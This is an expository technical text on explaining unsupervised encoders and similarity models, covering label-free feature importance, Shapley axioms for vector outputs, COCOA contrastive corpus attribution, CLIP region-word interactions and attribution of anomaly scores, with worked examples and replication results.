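### Why there is no coordinate to pick

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates the problem with an idealised prostate cancer model that returns a patient's risk of dying with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask about either risk, or about their difference, which is the effect of the treatment.

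There is no such choice with the coordinates of a representation. Nobody specified what the third coordinate should measure, and nobody knows what it does measure. Its position in the list is also arbitrary. If an engineer swaps the second and third coordinates, along with the matching weights in the decoder, the autoencoder rebuilds every photograph exactly as before. Even if an attribution for the third coordinate were perfectly accurate, the reader still wouldn't know what it explained.

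Reporting a separate attribution for every pairing of an input value with a coordinate is also impractical. One encoder that Crabbé and van der Schaar study turns a small colour photograph of 3,072 values into 512 coordinates, which would make about 1.6 million attributions for one photograph.

### Weighting the coordinates by their own values

Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution starts from an ordinary classifier. Analysts usually explain the class with the highest probability. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest explaining every class and weighting each explanation by the probability of its class. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", a pixel's score is 0.9 times its attribution for "cat" plus 0.1 times its attribution for "dog". When one class has nearly all the probability, the result is close to the usual explanation.

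Write a_i(f_j, x) for the attribution of feature i when the analyst explains output j at the input x. The combined score is

$$b_i=\sum_j f_j(x)\,a_i(f_j,x).$$

With a thousand classes this seems to need a thousand explanations. But many attribution methods, including the Shapley value, are linear, so the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. The analyst can therefore add up the outputs first and explain the result once:

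$$b_i=a_i(g_x,x),\qquad g_x(x')=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x').$$

The input to explain, x, stays fixed, and only x' varies as the method removes features. The numbers f_j(x) are therefore constant weights.

For an encoder, they keep the formula and replace the class probabilities with the coordinates of the representation. The target function becomes

$$g_x(x')=\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. They call the attributions for this function label-free feature importance. In software it takes only a thin wrapper around the encoder, and any linear attribution method can then run on it.

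The coordinates are not probabilities, so the weights need a new justification. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a coordinate is typically the activation of an artificial neuron. A neuron inactive for this input has the value zero, so it drops out of the sum, and a strongly active one gets more weight.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the last layer of their encoder for handwritten digits has no activation function, so its coordinates can be negative and zero doesn't mean "off". Second, even when zero does mean "off", a feature gets no credit for switching a neuron off. If a dark patch in the photograph switches off a neuron that is active for the baseline, the formula multiplies that change by zero.

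### What a squared length means

By efficiency, the attributions add up to g_x(x) minus the payoff with no features. The first term is the inner product of f(x) with itself, which is the sum of the squared coordinates, or the squared length of the representation. So

$$\sum_i b_i=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-b_0.$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar call b₀ a constant baseline. It is the same for all features of one input, but it differs between inputs, because g_x does. With a single baseline input r, b₀ equals ⟨f(x), f(r)⟩, and the total is

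$$\langle f(x),\,f(x)-f(r)\rangle.$$

The attributions therefore sum to the part of the change in the representation from r to x that lies along f(x), multiplied by the length of f(x).

This quantity is hard to interpret. A lender has some idea of whether 40 points on a credit score is a lot, but a squared length of 40 means nothing to a user who doesn't know the encoder. It may not mean much even to one who does, since an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its inputs, which gives no particular meaning to length. The representations (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a squared length of 25, though they may belong to very different photographs. The total can also be zero when the representation has changed. If the baseline maps to (1, 1) and the input to (1, 0), the change is (0, −1), which is at right angles to f(x).

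The unit is the square of whatever unit the coordinates have, so doubling every coordinate quadruples every attribution.

Some encoders rescale each representation to a length of 1. The squared length is then 1 for every input, and with a single baseline the total is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(r). This is easier to interpret, because search engines and recommender systems already use that cosine as a measure of similarity. It also helps if the baseline is a natural comparison. For heartbeat recordings, Crabbé and van der Schaar used the average normal heartbeat, so their attributions for an abnormal heartbeat at least start from something a cardiologist would recognise. (Replacing the weights f(x) with the representation of another input would turn the target function into a measure of similarity to that input.)

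### Dividing the whole vector

The analyst could also skip the target function and divide the representation itself. The payoff v(S) is then a vector with m coordinates, and each feature's share Φ_i is a vector too. The four axioms carry over with vectors in place of single numbers, so a null player is a feature that changes none of the coordinates.

Biccari and colleagues asked whether these axioms allow a rule that mixes coordinates. Their motivating case was a medical model that predicts several related quantities at once, such as a person's age and metabolic risk score. A fair division of the age prediction should perhaps account for how the same blood test affected the risk score.

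They proved that, under the four axioms, each coordinate of a feature's share depends only on the same coordinate of the payoffs and equals the ordinary Shapley value for that coordinate. They call this rigidity.

A short proof uses the uniqueness theorem for single numbers. Suppose that only the age coordinate of a game ever has a non-zero payoff, but a rule that obeys the axioms still assigns the features shares c_i of metabolic risk. There is no metabolic risk to divide, so by efficiency the c_i add up to zero. By the other axioms, c_i is zero for a null player, equal for interchangeable features and additive across games.

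Adding the stray shares c_i to the ordinary Shapley values φ_i for age gives sums φ_i + c_i that satisfy all four axioms for the age game, because the c_i leave the total unchanged and break none of the other conditions. But only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms, so φ_i + c_i = φ_i, and every c_i is zero. The shares of age also satisfy the single-number axioms, so they must be the Shapley values φ_i. Since any vector game is a sum of games with one non-zero coordinate each, additivity extends the result to every vector game.

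Biccari and colleagues instead extend the proof by unanimity games from single numbers to vectors.

Suppose we mix the attributions for two outputs by adding, to each feature's share of the age prediction, the amount by which its share of metabolic risk exceeds the average share. These additions sum to zero, so efficiency still holds, as do symmetry and additivity. But a feature that affects neither output gets a negative share of the age prediction whenever the average share of metabolic risk is positive, which violates the null player axiom.

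The theorem restricts the attributions but not the model's design. Biccari and colleagues trained one network to predict age, metabolic risk and sex from the blood and clinical measurements of 15,931 people, and compared it with three separate networks. The two approaches gave nearly the same overall importance to each measurement, with cosine similarities between 0.97 and 0.99.

The theorem applies only when the axioms govern the vectors themselves. An analyst who first reduces the vector to a single number can still mix coordinates. Outputs whose coordinates constrain one another need a separate treatment. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) gives one for class probabilities, including an earlier uniqueness proof.

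### From the vector to the label-free score

Crabbé and van der Schaar do reduce the vector to a single number first. By linearity, when the attribution method is the Shapley value, their score for feature i is

$$b_i=\sum_j f_j(x)\,\phi_i(f_j)=\langle f(x),\Phi_i\rangle.$$

Geometrically, a feature's score is the projection of its vector of Shapley values onto the direction of f(x), multiplied by the length of f(x). The part of the vector perpendicular to f(x) doesn't affect the score. If f(x) is (1, 1), a feature with the vector (5, −5) scores 0 and a feature with the vector (1, 0) scores 1, although the first feature moved the representation about seven times as far.

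The scores satisfy all four axioms for the game built from g_x, but they are not additive in the encoder because f appears twice in g_x. Averaging the outputs of two encoders also averages the vectors Φ_i, but the label-free scores then include extra terms in which one encoder's coordinates multiply the other's. The axioms also don't require the weights to be f(x). Any other fixed weights would give another target function and another set of scores that add up exactly.

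*MEDALLION* (2026), a method for explaining low-dimensional maps of data, avoids the weights. It attributes each coordinate separately and then adds up the absolute values for each feature. The feature with the vector (5, −5) would score 10. These scores have no signs and no longer add up to a change in any output.

### Rotations and rescaling

Since the coordinates have no names, an explanation shouldn't depend on how the encoder arranges them. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating or reflecting the representation, or reordering its coordinates, doesn't change their scores. Such a transformation T preserves inner products by definition, so ⟨Tf(x), Tf(x')⟩ equals ⟨f(x), f(x')⟩ for every x', and the target function and its attributions stay the same.

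Other rearrangements do change the scores. Suppose an encoder takes two features and outputs both, so f = (x1, x2), and we explain the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The table compares this encoder with three variants.

| Encoder output | f(x) | Vector of x1 | Vector of x2 | Label-free scores | Sums of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
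| The same, rotated clockwise by 45° | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| (x1, 10·x2) | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | 1 and 100 | 1 and 10 |
| (x1, x2 + 9) | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 10 | 1 and 1 |

Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 raises the score of x2 from 1 to 100. One factor of 10 comes from the feature's larger effect and the other from the larger weight. Adding 9 to the second coordinate instead leaves the effects of both features unchanged but multiplies the score of x2 by 10, because it shifts the origin from which the encoding's length is measured.

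A later linear layer could undo any of these changes. For example, dividing its weight on the second coordinate by 10 cancels the multiplication by 10. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's digit autoencoder, the encoder ends in a linear layer and the decoder begins with one, so an engineer could rescale one coordinate of the encoder's output, adjust the decoder to compensate, and get identical reconstructions with very different label-free scores.

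Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this kind of change on trained classifiers by applying an invertible linear transformation to the last hidden representation and putting the inverse into the final layer. On a data set of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average. The list of each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed. On average, only 72% of the images on either the old or the new list were on both. For a network trained on colour photographs, the average change in cosine similarity was smaller, at 0.05, and the overlap was again 72%. Cain did not compute attributions, but label-free scores are calculated from the same inner products.

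Whether this is a fault depends on how the representation is used. If the company uses it to find the nearest neighbours of a photograph, distances matter, and multiplying a coordinate by 10 makes that coordinate dominate the search, so the scores of 1 and 100 reflect a real difference. If the company trains a linear classifier on the representation, the scale is mostly an accident of training, and so is the ratio of 100.

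Training can also fix the scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models, which represent users and items as vectors and predict interest from their inner products. Many training methods add a penalty that discourages large weights. When the penalty applied only to the product of the two sets of vectors, each coordinate could be rescaled without changing the predictions. In an extreme case, one choice of scales made every item completely dissimilar to every other. When the penalty applied to each set separately, as in the common technique of weight decay, the solution was unique except for rotations. Rotations are exactly the changes that don't affect label-free scores, so for models like these the invariance result covers every change that training leaves open.

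The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks, where different layers often have different penalties. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training that leaves angles unconstrained, and that fixing every vector's length at 1 prevents rescaling.

An analyst who receives a finished encoder can choose a scale too. Cain describes one option, whitening, which is a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and equally spread out. Label-free scores computed after whitening would not depend on how the encoder scaled its coordinates. But whitening also enlarges directions in which the data hardly vary, and those may contain little except noise.

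### The masking test

To check whether the scores identify important features, Crabbé and van der Schaar used three encoders, all trained without labels.

| Data | Encoder's training | Coordinates | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits, 784 pixels | Removing added noise | 4 | Black image |
| ECG5000: heartbeats, 140 time steps | Reconstructing normal heartbeats | 64 | Average normal heartbeat |
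| CIFAR-10: colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels | SimCLR, which pulls together the representations of altered copies of an image | 512 | Blurred copy of the photograph |

They replaced the highest-scoring features of each input with their baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. It moved sharply when they masked the first few features, then more slowly, and it moved further than when they masked features at random. Integrated gradients did better on all three data sets than the other methods they combined with the target function.

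None of these methods computes exact Shapley values. Saliency uses the slope of g_x at the input, and the slopes don't add up to the total. Integrated gradients, Gradient Shap and DeepLift are all meant to satisfy efficiency. Gradient Shap averages slopes at random points between the baseline and the input, and DeepLift passes differences from the baseline back through the network. The test uses only the ranking of the features, so it doesn't check the sum.

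The test can't reveal a badly scaled coordinate either, because it measures movement in the encoder's own coordinates. In the example with the second coordinate multiplied by 10, masking x1 moves the representation by 1 and masking x2 moves it by 10, which seems to confirm that x2 matters more. The test is better at finding features that the projection onto f(x) misses, like the one with the vector (5, −5). The good results suggest that such features were too rare in these three data sets to spoil the ranking.

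Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran a stricter version of the test on the digits. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from the data and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Its error rose more than when they removed random pixels, so the highest-scoring pixels held information that the new autoencoder could not recover from the others.

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments with the original code. Both confirmed the results for digits and heartbeats, but neither reproduced the original curves for colour photographs. Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, found that masking the highest-scoring pixels no longer beat masking random ones. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found that it still did when the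 pixels were scored with integrated gradients or Gradient Shap. The original team told both groups that the newly trained SimCLR encoders probably had different weights. If so, how well the ranking works on these photographs depends partly on random variation between training runs.

Pariza and colleagues then found that the method worked on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, but failed on Cora, a network of 2,708 academic publications linked by citations. On Cora, isolating the highest-scoring publications did no better than isolating random ones. The researchers attribute this failure to the gradients, which are unreliable when the input consists of links that either exist or don't. If so, the weakness is in the attribution methods they used, and the result doesn't show whether the target function works for graphs.

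The results also depended on the baseline. With an inverted copy of each digit as the baseline instead of a black image, and the masking adjusted to match, none of the original patterns held, and the representation stopped changing after about 10% of the pixels were masked.

### Comparing encoders trained on different tasks

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose using label-free scores to compare encoders. They trained three autoencoders on the digits, one to reconstruct the image, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing pixels. They also trained a classifier with labels and took the representation from its second-to-last layer. They scored every pixel to produce a saliency map for each encoder, then correlated the maps.

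The correlations between different tasks ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps resembled those of the autoencoders about as much as the autoencoders' maps resembled one another. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the representations are not interchangeable, and that training with labels changes the maps no more than switching to another task without labels. For comparison, they cite a study that found similar correlations between where two people look in an image.

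Two studies found similar correlations for the same four tasks, from 0.32 to 0.44 in Pariza and colleagues and from 0.30 to 0.45 in Langezaal and colleagues. The average correlation was 0.41 instead of 0.38 when integrated gradients replaced Gradient Shap and a fifth encoder of a quite different design was included. Langezaal and colleagues treat the higher average as a point in favour of integrated gradients, but better agreement between encoders trained for different purposes doesn't show that the attributions are more accurate.

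It is less clear that the tasks caused the differences, because the comparison covers only pairs of encoders trained on different tasks. Two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting points might also disagree, especially since they could end up with different scales for their four coordinates. A correlation of 0.4 between tasks would be weak evidence of a task effect if the correlation within a task were 0.5, but much stronger evidence if it were 0.9.

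### When the coordinates might have names

Some developers try to give the coordinates meanings. A variational autoencoder represents each input by a range of likely values for each coordinate instead of a single value. A penalty in its training, whose strength is usually written β, can encourage each coordinate to track one property of the image, such as a shape's size or position. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. If this worked perfectly, the analyst could explain the "size" coordinate by itself, as with any named output, and wouldn't need a weighted sum.

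Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether the coordinates of such encoders have distinct saliency maps. They trained 120 encoders on the digits and another 120 on dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes that vary in size, position and angle. They used two types of autoencoder and three values of β, and computed a separate map for each coordinate. If a higher β made the coordinates depend on different parts of the image, the correlation between their maps should have fallen as β increased. It fell slightly for the digits, with a rank correlation of −0.15 between β and the similarity of the maps, but rose for the shapes, where the rank correlation was 0.43.

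They suggest this is because a square's size and position both depend on where its edges are, so the same pixels matter for both.

The replications leave this result in some doubt. Pariza and colleagues reproduced it, but when they added a training penalty that favoured smooth saliency maps, the maps for the digits became clearly less alike as β rose. Langezaal and colleagues found that the maps became more alike in three of the four combinations of autoencoder and data set, but their results differed noticeably from the original, and the spread between runs was too wide for a firm conclusion. The original authors told them that these autoencoders vary a great deal between training runs.

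Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that adding up the separate coordinates' maps loses no interpretable information. Their experiment does not support a conclusion that strong, because two maps can highlight the same pixels for different reasons. Suppose one coordinate measures how far to the right a square is and another measures its width. Extending the square's left edge outwards lowers the first and raises the second. The vector of attributions for those edge pixels records the two effects separately, but they can cancel in the label-free score.

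## Similarity to chosen examples

Label-free scores measure how much each pixel contributes to a photograph's similarity to itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that this similarity may mean nothing to a person. Someone looking at a photograph of a dog is more likely to ask why the encoder places it near other dogs, or which parts make it resemble a cat. A high score also doesn't show where the representation moves when the pixel is removed. It may move towards cats, or to a place where no real photograph lies.

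### The full input always scores 1

Lin and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations:

$$s(x',x)=\frac{\langle f(x'),f(x)\rangle}{\lVert f(x')\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

RELAX, an earlier method, explains the cosine similarity between the altered input x' and the original x, while Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner-product score doesn't divide by the lengths. With the cosine, the full input always scores s(x, x) = 1, so the attributions for a single baseline r sum to 1 − s(r, x), as they did for encoders that rescale every representation to length 1.

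Any input has a similarity of 1 to itself, whether it is a sharp photograph of a dog, a picture of random noise or a language model's reply. The attributions sum to 1 minus the baseline's similarity to the input, so the total varies between inputs only because the baseline resembles some of them more than others. If a black image has a similarity of 0.3 to one photograph and 0.5 to another, the totals are 0.7 and 0.5, regardless of what the encoder has detected in either photograph. If the baseline is a blurred copy of each photograph, the total measures how far blurring moves the representation.

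### A corpus and a foil

Lin and colleagues replace the input with examples that the analyst chooses. The corpus is a set of examples of interest, such as 100 photographs of dogs. The foil is what the analyst wants to compare them with, such as photographs of cats or a random sample of all photographs. For a corpus C and foil examples v_1 to v_m, the target function is the mean similarity to the corpus minus the mean similarity to the foil:

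$$\gamma(x')=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s(x',c)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}s(x',v_k).$$

COCOA (contrastive corpus attribution) applies an ordinary attribution method to this function. If the method satisfies efficiency, the attributions add up to γ(x) − γ(r). The unit is a difference in cosine similarity. Because γ(x) is not fixed in advance, the total can be positive, negative or zero.

The formula simplifies if we divide every representation by its length. Write u(x') for the resulting vector of length 1. The cosine is then an inner product of two such vectors, and the averages can move inside it:

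$$\gamma(x')=\langle u(x'),d\rangle,\qquad d=\bar u_{\text{corpus}}-\bar u_{\text{foil}}.$$

The vector d points from the average foil example to the average corpus example, and γ is the projection of u(x') onto d, multiplied by the length of d. Each feature's attribution is calculated the same way from its vector of Shapley values for u. As with label-free scores, movement perpendicular to d doesn't contribute to the attribution.

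The analyst can compare these scores across photographs because d stays the same, whereas label-free scores used different weights for each photograph. Spaniels and terriers probably have similar average representations, so contrasting them gives a short d and therefore small attributions. As with label-free scores, rescaling a single coordinate can still change the result.

Lin and colleagues also prove that if the corpus contains several groups, γ is the average of the groups' separate values, weighted by group size. By additivity, the same is true of the attributions. With 80 huskies and 20 pugs in the corpus, a long snout could get a positive attribution even though it makes the photograph less like a pug.

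### Changing the foil can change the sign

In this example, an encoder outputs vectors with two coordinates, and a photograph of a dog has two features, a long snout and a collar. The average vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for dogs, (0, 1) for cats and (1, 0) for wolves. The encoder maps the photograph to (0.8, 0.6), the blurred baseline to (0.6, 0.8), the photograph with only the snout visible to (1, 0), and the photograph with only the collar visible to (0, 1). All of these vectors have length 1.

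With dogs as the corpus, d is (0.8, −0.4) when the foil is cats and (−0.2, 0.6) when it is wolves. The first row of the table uses no foil. Since the photograph has the same representation as the average dog, that row also shows the photograph's similarity to itself.

| Foil | Neither | Snout only | Collar only | Both | Snout gets | Collar gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
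| Cats | 0.16 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Wolves | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.32 | −0.16 |

The snout makes the photograph more like a dog than a cat, but also more like a wolf than a dog. Its attribution therefore changes from 0.72 to −0.48 when wolves replace cats, even though the photograph, the encoder and the corpus stay the same. The collar's attribution changes from negative to positive.

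The total in the last row is −0.16, although the photograph is closer to dogs than to wolves by 0.20, because the blurred copy was closer to dogs by a larger margin, 0.36. COCOA makes comparisons with both a foil (here, wolves) and a baseline (the blurred copy), and a reader needs to know both to interpret the total.

### Blurring and restoring pixels

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on three image encoders. Two were trained without labels: SimCLR on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and SimSiam on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The third was a network that they trained with radiologists' labels to tell normal from abnormal bone X-rays. They used the output of its second-to-last layer as the representation.

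They explained 250 images for each of the first two encoders and 50 for the X-ray encoder, and repeated each experiment five times. Each corpus was 100 training images from one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. They proved that if no coordinate is negative, about 1,060 foil images are enough to estimate an input's average similarity to the foil to within 0.05 with 99% probability. An error of 0.05 would be large for CIFAR-10, where the average contrastive similarity in the tests was below 0.07. But this is a worst-case bound, and results barely changed when they varied the foil from 100 to 5,000 images. A corpus of a single image could also work well, and corpus size made little difference above 20 images.

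In the insertion test, they started with a blurred image and restored the pixels with the highest attributions first. In the deletion test, they started with the original and blurred those pixels first. They recorded a score at each step and computed the area under the curve. Good attributions give a high area for insertion and a low one for deletion.

Lin and colleagues first recorded the contrastive similarity γ. COCOA did best throughout, but it had ranked the pixels by their effect on γ. They call this test a sanity check and the result "perhaps unsurprising".

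The second score was the probability that a classifier assigned to the corpus class. For SimCLR and SimSiam, the classifier was a linear one trained on the representations with class labels. For the X-rays, it was the network's own final layer. This test is more independent of the method, but it requires labels. Choosing a corpus of abnormal X-rays also requires knowing which ones are abnormal. The table gives the results for images in the corpus class, using RISE. This attribution method scores each pixel by the average output over random masks that leave it visible.

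| Encoder | Test | Label-free | COCOA | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Insertion | 0.396 | 0.456 | 0.269 |
| SimCLR | Deletion | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.268 |
| SimSiam | Insertion | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.329 |
| SimSiam | Deletion | 0.283 | 0.256 | 0.329 |
| X-ray network | Insertion | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.624 |
| X-ray network | Deletion | 0.600 | 0.415 | 0.629 |

The label-free column uses cosine similarity to the image itself. In the insertion test on the X-rays, this method beat a random order by 0.080, while COCOA beat a random order by 0.216. The gain required both parts of the target function. A corpus without a foil scored 0.701, and self-similarity with a foil scored 0.730. COCOA also won nearly all the comparisons that used integrated gradients or Gradient Shap. One exception was the insertion test for SimSiam with integrated gradients, where COCOA scored 0.386 and the label-free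 method scored 0.403.

The difference was larger when the corpus came from another class, for example when Lin and colleagues asked what made a normal X-ray resemble abnormal ones. COCOA scored 0.590 for insertion with RISE, compared with 0.406 for a random order and 0.330 for the label-free method. The label-free method favours pixels that make the X-ray look like itself, and these tend to count against the other class. On ImageNet, COCOA again did best, but the highlighted pixels made a photograph only slightly more like the other class, whose probability stayed below 0.2% on average, far too low to change the prediction.

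These tests check rankings of pixels, like the masking tests of label-free scores. RISE has the best results in the table, but its scores need not add up to the total, so those results don't depend on efficiency.

Lin and colleagues also used COCOA to study why SimCLR's representations are robust to some alterations of a photograph and not others. They explained the altered copy, with the original as the corpus and random photographs as the foil. For an English springer spaniel, the dog's face had high attributions in every copy that the linear classifier still labelled correctly. When they rotated the photograph by 90 degrees, the classifier labelled it a llama and the high attributions moved to the body. This suggests that the correct label depends on the face, but the evidence is only a few examples.

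### A caption as the corpus

With CLIP, a model from OpenAI, an analyst can describe a corpus in words instead of collecting images. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder are trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. The analyst can therefore use the caption "This is a photo of a dog" as the corpus and "This is a photo of a cat" as the foil.

Lin and colleagues did this with RISE, using 20,000 masks per photograph. In a street scene, the bicycle got the highest attributions when they contrasted "bicycle" with captions for the CIFAR-100 classes, and the car did when they used "car" as the corpus. With other captions, the method picked out a bee instead of a flower and a mountain instead of clouds. The label-free attributions for the mountain photograph were scattered over the mountain and the clouds. The pictures are hand-picked, the reader judges the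 results by eye, and there is no count of how often the method fails.

The captions specify which output to explain, which is the first function of a label. Nobody has to label any particular photograph, but CLIP learned what the words mean from photographs that people had captioned.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a related method that explains the distance to one chosen image or caption. In a comparison of a bee picture with a fly picture, the wings reduced the distance and the bee's stripes increased it.

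### When the model has learned nothing about the corpus

Lin and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that COCOA cannot explain a corpus if the model has learned nothing about it. Suppose an encoder's representation doesn't reflect a rare bone disease, and the corpus is 20 X-rays of patients who have it. Their average representation will still differ a little from the foil's, by chance or because all 20 X-rays came from the same hospital. The vector d then points in this accidental direction. The attributions still add up exactly, so their sum doesn't reveal the problem.

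The paper leaves detecting such cases to future work. A partial check would be to compute γ for more X-rays, with and without the disease, and see whether those with the disease score higher. This requires more labelled examples, and a hospital's markings could still produce a false pass if the new X-rays came from that hospital.

### Which word goes with which region

If an explanation of image-caption similarity gives one number to each region and each word, it cannot show which regions the model matched to which words. For example, if a photograph contains a dog and a ball and the caption mentions both, both regions and both words may get high scores even if the model has matched the word "dog" to the ball. Several recent methods therefore attribute the similarity to region-word pairs.

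Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extend integrated gradients to two encoders. They divide the change in the image's representation among its regions and the change in the caption's representation among its words, so every region and every word gets a vector. The score for a pair is the inner product of its two vectors. For an image a and a caption b, with a black image r_a and a row of padding symbols r_b as the baselines, the scores add up to

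$$s(a,b)-s(r_a,b)-s(a,r_b)+s(r_a,r_b).$$

This is exact apart from a small error in computing the integrals. But the sum equals the similarity s(a, b) only if the other three terms cancel or are close to zero. Suppose the image and caption score 0.30, the black image and caption score 0.15, the image and padding score 0.18, and the black image and padding score 0.12. The pair scores then add up to 0.09.

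Moeller and colleagues assume that the three terms are near zero and describe the result as an approximation. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), an earlier version for pairs of texts, makes the sum exact by using a baseline that scores zero with every input. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, this requires fine-tuning the model, but the scores for an unmodified model correlate well with the exact ones. A good correlation supports the ranking of pairs but gives little evidence about whether their scores add up to the right total.

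Moeller and colleagues selected a word such as "clock" and checked whether the region with the highest score lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's CLIP on a standard set of captioned photographs, it did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. When they replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a wrong one, the score between that word and the original object's region fell in 95.2% of cases. However, they attribute to a late layer of the encoders, where each position already contains information from other parts of the image or caption.

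Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, start from a game instead. The players are the image regions and the pieces of text, and the payoff of a subset M is the cosine similarity when everything else is masked. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates this payoff by a constant, one term per player and one term per pair:

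$$v(M)\approx e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

It chooses the terms that minimise the average squared error over random masks, in which each player stays visible with probability p. A higher p puts more weight on lightly masked inputs, which look more like real ones. The resulting pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom. They don't satisfy efficiency, so the terms add up to the fitted similarity but only approximately to the actual similarity.

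For example, suppose the payoff is 1 if the word "brown", the word "dog" and the region with the dog are all visible, and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the best fit has a constant of 1/8, a coefficient of −1/4 for each player and 1/2 for each pair. Without the constant, the terms add up to 0.75 instead of 1. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) developed a version that does satisfy efficiency. In this example, it gives −1/6 to each player and 1/2 to each pair, which add up to 1.

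Baniecki and colleagues tested both versions on images made by joining four photographs, with a caption naming all four objects. They measured what share of the interaction strength had the right sign, positive between a word and its own photograph and negative elsewhere. The Faith-Shap version scored 0.86 and the Banzhaf version with p = 0.7 scored 0.85, so giving up the exact sum barely lowered the score here. Ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37, and a random method would score 0.25. Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92, but its interaction scores were worse at predicting the similarity of masked inputs, probably because they leave out the effects of single players and of pairs within the image or within the caption.

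The Banzhaf version is also faster to compute. Because each player stays visible independently of the rest, the analyst can mask images and captions separately and combine every masked image with every masked caption. A thousand of each gives a million payoffs from 2,000 encoder runs. One explanation computed this way showed that CLIP had matched the word "doll" to a part of the picture that read "dollar".

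The sum also depends on what counts as a player. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP that splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". The paper groups such pieces into phrases, which makes the fit more reliable for long captions. In one example, turning a medical image upside down lowers its similarity to the caption from 0.4587 to 0.3061, whereas the similarity of either version to itself would be 1.

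*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares Moeller and colleagues' pair scores with where people look. In a well-known 1999 experiment, people looked at a cake more after hearing "the boy will eat" than after hearing "the boy will move", even before anyone mentioned the cake. Shankar and colleagues computed scores for the 18 pictures from that experiment. In all four CLIP models they tried, the object that fitted the verb outscored the other objects by significantly more after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move". A comparison using only the text encoder showed no significant effect.

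The paper states that the pair scores sum to the similarity, which is only approximately true for unmodified models. Before the scores were used, the negative ones were set to zero and the rest were rescaled to add up to 1, because this worked best. The success of the prediction therefore depends on how the positive scores are spread over the picture, not on the original sum.

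## An anomaly score

A bank may have records of millions of ordinary transfers but no confirmed case of fraud to show what a detector should catch. It can still fit a model to the ordinary transfers and score each new one by how unusual it is. Unlike an encoder, this model outputs a single number, and a higher number means a more unusual transfer, so the analyst doesn't need to construct a target function.

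A common score is the negative logarithm of the density that the model assigns to the input. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, this score is, up to a constant,

$$e(x)=\tfrac12\,(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The score is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each additional nat means the density is lower by a factor of about 2.7. The constant depends on whether the bank records amounts in euros or cents, but it cancels when we subtract one score from another.

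### What zero means

This example has two independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is half the sum of their squares, so the input (3, 1) scores 5. The table shows two ways to divide this score.

| Removed features | Neither | x1 only | x2 only | Both | x1 gets | x2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the population | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
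| Take their least anomalous value | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

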